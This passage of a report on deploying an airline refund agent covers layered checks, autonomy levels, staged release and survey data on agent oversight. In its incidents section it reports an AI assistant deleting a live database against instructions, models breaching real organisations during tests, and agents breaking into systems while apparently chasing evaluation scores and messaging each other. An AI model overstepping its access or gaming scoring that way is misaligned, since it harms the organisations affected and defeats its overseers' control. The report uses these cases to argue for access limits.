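| Follows a policy in which a clerk typed 84 hours for 48 | Misses it | Misses it, if the program copies the error | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

A software check on the refund amount should come first, because it takes little compute and covers the new rule. A comparison with the payment record catches a different kind of mistake. A reviewer is most useful for conditions that depend on the conversation. To catch the misprint, a person has to compare the policy with the original decision before the policy is published.

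A second check adds little if it misses the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the agent gets 200 refunds wrong in a day, software stops 150 of them, and a reviewer working alone would stop 160. If their misses are unrelated, 10 wrong refunds get through, which is within the airline's limit of 20. If the software also misses everything the reviewer misses, 40 get through.

The airline can measure this by planting known mistakes of each type in its test copy of the booking system and recording which checks stop them. It should also send correct refunds through, because a check that wrongly blocks 3% of the 9,800 correct refunds gives staff nearly 300 extra cases a day.

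## Deciding how much the agent may do alone

Even with every check in place, the airline has to decide which of the agent's actions need a person's approval beforehand, which a person can review afterwards, and which need neither. A single rule for all actions would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Looking up the wrong booking wastes a few seconds, but cancelling the wrong flight can leave a customer stranded.

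### Assisting a person or replacing one

How reliable an agent must be depends partly on whether anyone checks its output before it reaches the customer. Rabanser and colleagues call it augmentation when a person reviews and approves the output first, and automation when the output is the final action. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation.

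They use the distinction to explain why coding assistants spread so widely despite their errors. A programmer can read the proposed code and test it before anyone depends on it. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, reports that since late 2025 the share of projects showing coding-agent activity has more than doubled on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

The airline could use the same agent, which gets 90% of refunds right, either to draft refunds for staff or to handle them alone. With 10,000 refunds a day, staff would have to correct 1,000 drafts, whereas an agent acting alone would give 1,000 customers the wrong result.

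Having staff approve the agent's drafts works only if they notice the bad ones, and a clerk who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may barely read the next one. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls collaboration between people and agents on multi-step tasks "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". The airline can measure how well its own staff catch errors by mixing in some deliberately wrong drafts and counting how many they stop.

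The airline can choose from at least four levels of autonomy. The agent can draft an action for a person to carry out, act once a person approves, act and have a person review the result later, or act alone. The airline should set the level separately for each kind of action.

### Which actions need approval

If the airline can undo an action, it has time to find a mistake. If it can't, approval has to come first or not at all. Whether approval is worth its cost then depends on how likely the action is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. Approval pays for itself when

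*p* × *C* × *d* > *a*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *C* is the damage if it is, *d* is the share of wrong actions that the approver stops, and *a* is the cost of one approval.

Suppose an approval takes $1 of staff time, staff stop 90% of errors, and an ordinary failure costs $100, as before. Approval then saves money if the agent is wrong more than 1.1% of the time. An agent that just meets the 99.8% target is wrong 0.2% of the time, so approving every ordinary refund would spend $1 to prevent an average of 18 cents of damage. But if the agent gets 40% of refunds under Friday's rule wrong, each approval prevents an average of $36 of damage. If a wrongly cancelled flight home costs $2,000, approval saves money once the agent makes that mistake more than once in 1,800 cancellations.

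The value of *p* comes from the airline's tests, and it holds only under conditions like the ones they covered. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to how far a request lies outside those conditions, so the harness should rely on facts it can look up:

- Has a rule that applies to this booking changed since the last test?
- Is the fare type missing from the test cases?
- Has the booking system or its documentation changed?
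- Is the agent's record longer than any in the tests?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, nobody knows *p*, and the agent should lose at least one level of autonomy for that request. The table applies this to some of the agent's actions, using invented costs.

| Action | Can the airline undo it? | Harm if wrong | Tested conditions | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking or preview a refund | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Neither approval nor review | Neither approval nor review |
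| Refund an ordinary ticket | Yes, while the harness holds the request for an hour | $100 | Review of a sample | Approval |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if somebody notices | $100 | Review of a sample | Approval |
| Tell a customer what she will get back | No, and a court may hold the airline to it | $100 | Neither, if software has checked the amount | Approval |
| Refund a group when some have flown | Partly | $500 | Approval | Staff handle it |
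| Cancel one flight of a round trip | Often not, because someone else may book the seat | $2,000 | Approval | Staff handle it |

The row on refusals is easy to overlook. An agent that applies the old 24-hour window refuses the refund without sending the booking system a request, so an approval step that covers only changes to bookings isn't triggered. The customer won't complain either if she doesn't know that the airline owes her $340. The airline therefore has to require approval for refusals in cases covered by last Friday's rule.

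### How much autonomy deployed agents have

Most working agents in 2025 had little autonomy. The most detailed account is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use.

Of the 60 who answered, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The airline's refund takes about 20 steps. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, and the only team that let its agent explore freely did so in an isolated copy of its systems. Teams often released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. Some teams let the agent read data but not change it. These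 figures are a year old, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as fixed rates.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 calls a day would take one irreversible action a day on average. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see any review that happens later in a customer's own software.

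Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when needed. A programmer can do that on one screen, but nobody can watch 10,000 refund conversations a day, so the airline needs alarms that alert its staff to the ones they should check.

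Longer tasks still involve a lot of human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers agents that helped the company's researchers with tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. Some of them might have succeeded without it. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupt Claude Code, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Other people found the agent slow, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. OpenAI's figure is therefore only an upper limit on the share of successful tasks that needed human intervention.

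Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the news site VentureBeat that asked whether organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Each survey drew on a separate group of volunteers, only 140 of them in August, so part of the change may come from who answered. Of the organisations that test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or model feature pass its tests and then fail customers within the past year.

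Other surveys used different questions and got very different answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. In a November study by PYMNTS, 89% of large U.S. companies used agents, but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. Tata Consultancy Services found that 10% of companies let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. Together, these results suggest that many companies let agents act unsupervised to some extent, but few give them broad authority.

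### Is fragility what holds agents back?

One explanation for these limits is that agents fail too easily when conditions change, so companies don't dare leave them alone. Pan and colleagues' survey of people who build agents lends this some support. In it, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

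In the PYMNTS study, 51% of executives said internal barriers hold AI back more than technology does. Deloitte surveyed 501 business leaders between April and June 2026, and News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports their main barriers: 72% named the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about four points, so the three figures are too close to rank.

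Both groups may be right, because they face different problems. The builders' agents were already running, so their companies had solved enough of the data and integration problems to deploy them. Only 15% of the leaders in Deloitte's survey worked at companies with large, coordinated deployments.

Each rival explanation has some evidence behind it:

- **Data.** The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent for fans, according to Lorica, who also warns that most such accounts come from vendors or the companies themselves. A more reliable model would not have removed the need for that work.

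- **Integration.** Five of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that older systems, with their security and compliance requirements, restricted what the agent could do or where they could use it.

- **Cost.** Sostav reports that 39% of companies are still working out whether their AI projects justify the computing bill. The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews called running costs negligible, but they were comparing them with the pay of doctors and senior engineers. An airline that compares its agent with refund clerks has less room.

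- **Liability.** Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, says that responsibility for an agent's actions remains unsettled, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. This explanation overlaps with fragility, since an agent that made fewer mistakes would give customers fewer reasons to sue.

- **Security.** An agent that handles every honest request correctly may still obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a message. In the PYMNTS study, 78% of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, which could reflect this fear as much as doubts about reliability.

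The best evidence against the fragility explanation comes from Anthropic, which argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust mattered as well as the model's ability. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

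This evidence comes mostly from programming, where tests reveal many mistakes and saved copies let people undo them. It also comes from the company that sells the agent. Users can trust an agent more than it deserves. The survey that Pogorelec describes points to that problem, and some companies evidently leave agents unsupervised despite their fragility. More than half of the decision-makers had AI that could act on its own, yet 87% of them wanted better approval and control.

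Data, integration and cost probably determine whether a company gets an agent running. Fragility matters more when the company then decides what the agent may do without asking, but its effect on that decision is hard to separate from those of security and liability, and no survey here isolates it.

The airline can check whether reliability is limiting its agent's autonomy by asking what the agent still couldn't do if it never made a mistake. If the agent has no connection to the payment system, or the airline's lawyers insist that a person sign every refund over $500, further testing won't give it more autonomy. Without such obstacles, the agent's autonomy depends on how reliable it is.

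### Thousands of copies, one misreading

The airline's agent uses the same model and instructions in thousands of separate conversations. It can therefore misread a new rule in all of them on the same morning, and an average failure rate doesn't show that risk.

Two hypothetical agents each handle 10,000 requests a day and average about 99.8% success over a year, which is about 7,300 mistakes. The first makes 20 mistakes every day. The second makes five on a normal day, but on 11 days a year a new rule takes effect and it also gets all 500 affected requests wrong. A complaints team that can correct 20 cases a day would keep up with the first agent but need about a month to recover from each of the second agent's bad days.

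Correlated decisions, like repeated votes from one model, behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, so handling more requests doesn't even out the failures. With 10,000 requests a day and a 0.2% failure rate, the daily number of failures would typically vary by four or five around the average of 20 if failures were independent, but by about 45 if they had a correlation of only 0.01.

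Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested the effect in a simulated financial market. When they replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents, prices moved closer to the true value. They then gave every agent the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When only agents traded, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions, and a simulated market is very different from a refund desk. But the airline's copies also share one source, so a misprint in the policy would reach all of them at once.

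Shared errors also mean that a customer who is wrongly refused can't fix the problem by asking again. If each copy wrongly refused 2% of requests at random, a customer who asked three times would have an 8-in-a-million chance of being refused every time. But if every copy misreads the same 2% of requests, a customer with one of those requests will be refused however often she asks. Staff may even take the repeated answer as confirmation, since agreement between copies can make a shared mistake look reliable, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out. Relying on one model for many decisions is usually called *monoculture*, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recommends measuring the chance that every decision-maker fails the same person, as well as each one's average error.

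Buying models from several suppliers helps only partly, because the models share many errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. All 20 employers used the same job description, so some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for any of them.

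Staff who read the same unclear memo can also share a mistake, but they are less likely to all misread it the same way, and they can ask each other about it. The copies have one advantage, which is that a single corrected instruction reaches all of them immediately. This makes early detection especially useful, because an airline that notices the mistake after 30 requests can spare the other 470 customers.

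### Three incidents on live systems

In 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, a company that provides software for writing and running programs, deleted a live database that a business depended on. Rabanser and colleagues recount that its instructions forbade this, so a missing rule can't be the explanation. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. Read-only access would have prevented the loss whether or not it made that mistake.

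On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models may have done so because they mistook the organisations for part of the exercise. If so, they were reasoning from a false premise, as the airline's agent would be if a clerk had typed 84 hours instead of 48, and the people who configured the tests would share the blame for that premise.

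But the misconfiguration only explains how the models could reach real systems, not why they continued. That depends on their instructions and on whether they saw signs that the targets were real. If an agent sees no such signs, the test environment needs to be better built, but if it sees them and continues, the agent itself has a fault that could reappear in a correctly configured job.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation scored them. A misread setting explains less here, because their interest in scoring was outside the task. The agents also exchanged messages, so this was more than many copies independently making the same mistake. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents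 had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

The airline should limit what the agent can access, regardless of how it classifies its environment. Before each test, someone should confirm that the test copy of the booking system is cut off from the live one. On the live system, the agent should not have access to any action that requires approval, so that only the approver's click can trigger it.

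### Releasing the agent in stages

The Princeton researchers recommend requiring an agent to reach minimum scores before it moves from an isolated trial to real work. The airline can also require minimum scores before every increase in autonomy.

An agent that makes no mistakes in 1,500 requests has shown with 95% confidence that it meets the airline's 99.8% target, but an agent that is exactly 99.8% reliable would pass this test only 5% of the time. A larger trial can allow a few failures, and five or fewer in 5,300 requests gives the same confidence. The thresholds below are suggestions for this airline.

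| Stage | What the agent does | What staff do | Threshold for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Handles invented customers | Study every failure | No failures in 300 cases of each class |
| 2. Shadow | Works out a result for live requests, with no effect | Handle the requests without seeing its result | No failures in 600 requests of each class |
| 3. Approval | Prepares refunds and refusals | Approve or correct each one | At most 5 failures in 5,300 requests, both overall and under the new rule; staff stop 90% of planted errors |
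| 4. Small share | Acts alone on 5% of ordinary requests, with an hour's hold | Review every result | At most 5 failures in 5,300, with none among at least 250 under the new rule |
| 5. Full release | Acts alone on all ordinary requests | Review a sample of each class | To stay here: no more than 20 failures a day |

In the shadow stage, the agent and a clerk may disagree because the clerk applied the old rule from habit, so a second person should settle each disagreement against the amended policy. In the approval stage, the airline should count the agent's failures before staff correct them. At 500 affected requests a day, the new rule must stay in this stage for 11 days.

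Cancelling one flight of a round trip should stay at the approval stage, because the airline can't collect the 900,000 error-free trials its stricter target for these cancellations requires.

After full release, daily random checks won't confirm that the agent is meeting the target. If it fails on 0.2% of requests, a daily random sample of 200 will contain a failure on only one day in three. Sampling works better for finding a large problem in one class. If the agent starts getting 5% of a class wrong, 40 checks of that class have an 87% chance of including at least one failure. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence answers to experts and also check a random sample of high-confidence ones, which could reveal mistakes the agent made with high confidence.

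The airline can also watch figures that cover every request:

- **Refusals by age of booking.** Under the amended policy, a customer who booked between 24 and 48 hours ago and hasn't flown should almost never get a refusal. A jump in refusals for these bookings would strongly suggest that the agent has gone back to the old window.
- **Blocked requests and mismatched payments.** These count the mistakes that the software checks caught, and an increase suggests that more are getting past them too.
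- **Steps, failed look-ups and failed summaries.** Princeton University suggests that a change in how often an agent calls its tools might warn of failures to come, but treats this as a question for research.
- **Complaints and card disputes.** These can arrive weeks late, so a quiet week doesn't show that the agent did well that week.

The harness should reduce the agent's autonomy automatically when something goes wrong. For example, a class that gets 500 requests a day could go back to requiring approval after three confirmed failures of the same kind within an hour. An agent that meets the target fails about once a day in such a class, so chance alone would trigger this rule roughly once in ten years.

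Any change to the agent or its surroundings makes some earlier results out of date. How much testing the airline has to repeat depends on what changed.

| What changed | What to repeat | Until the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| A refund rule | The four-item test, then stages 1 to 4 for the affected class | Approval for that class only |
| The model version | All tests, from stage 1 | The old version keeps working |
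| Instructions, skills or summaries | The paired test, including requests that the change shouldn't affect | The old text stays in use |
| The booking or payment system | The tests with altered environments | Approval for every change to a booking |
| Nothing, for a month | A sample of all the tests | The agent carries on |

The airline writes its own refund rules, so it can run the first stage before a new rule takes effect. If it had done so last week, it would have known by Friday morning whether the agent could apply the 48-hour window in the test copy.

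A new model needs the fullest retest. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades can break an agent whose instructions and tests suit the old model, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one. The airline should specify an exact model version so that its supplier can't replace the model under the same name. It also needs a plan for when the supplier withdraws that version. Sostav reports that only 7% of companies have a company-wide plan for keeping work going while they change AI providers. The airline's plan would have to include enough trained staff to handle refunds while the replacement model goes through the stages.
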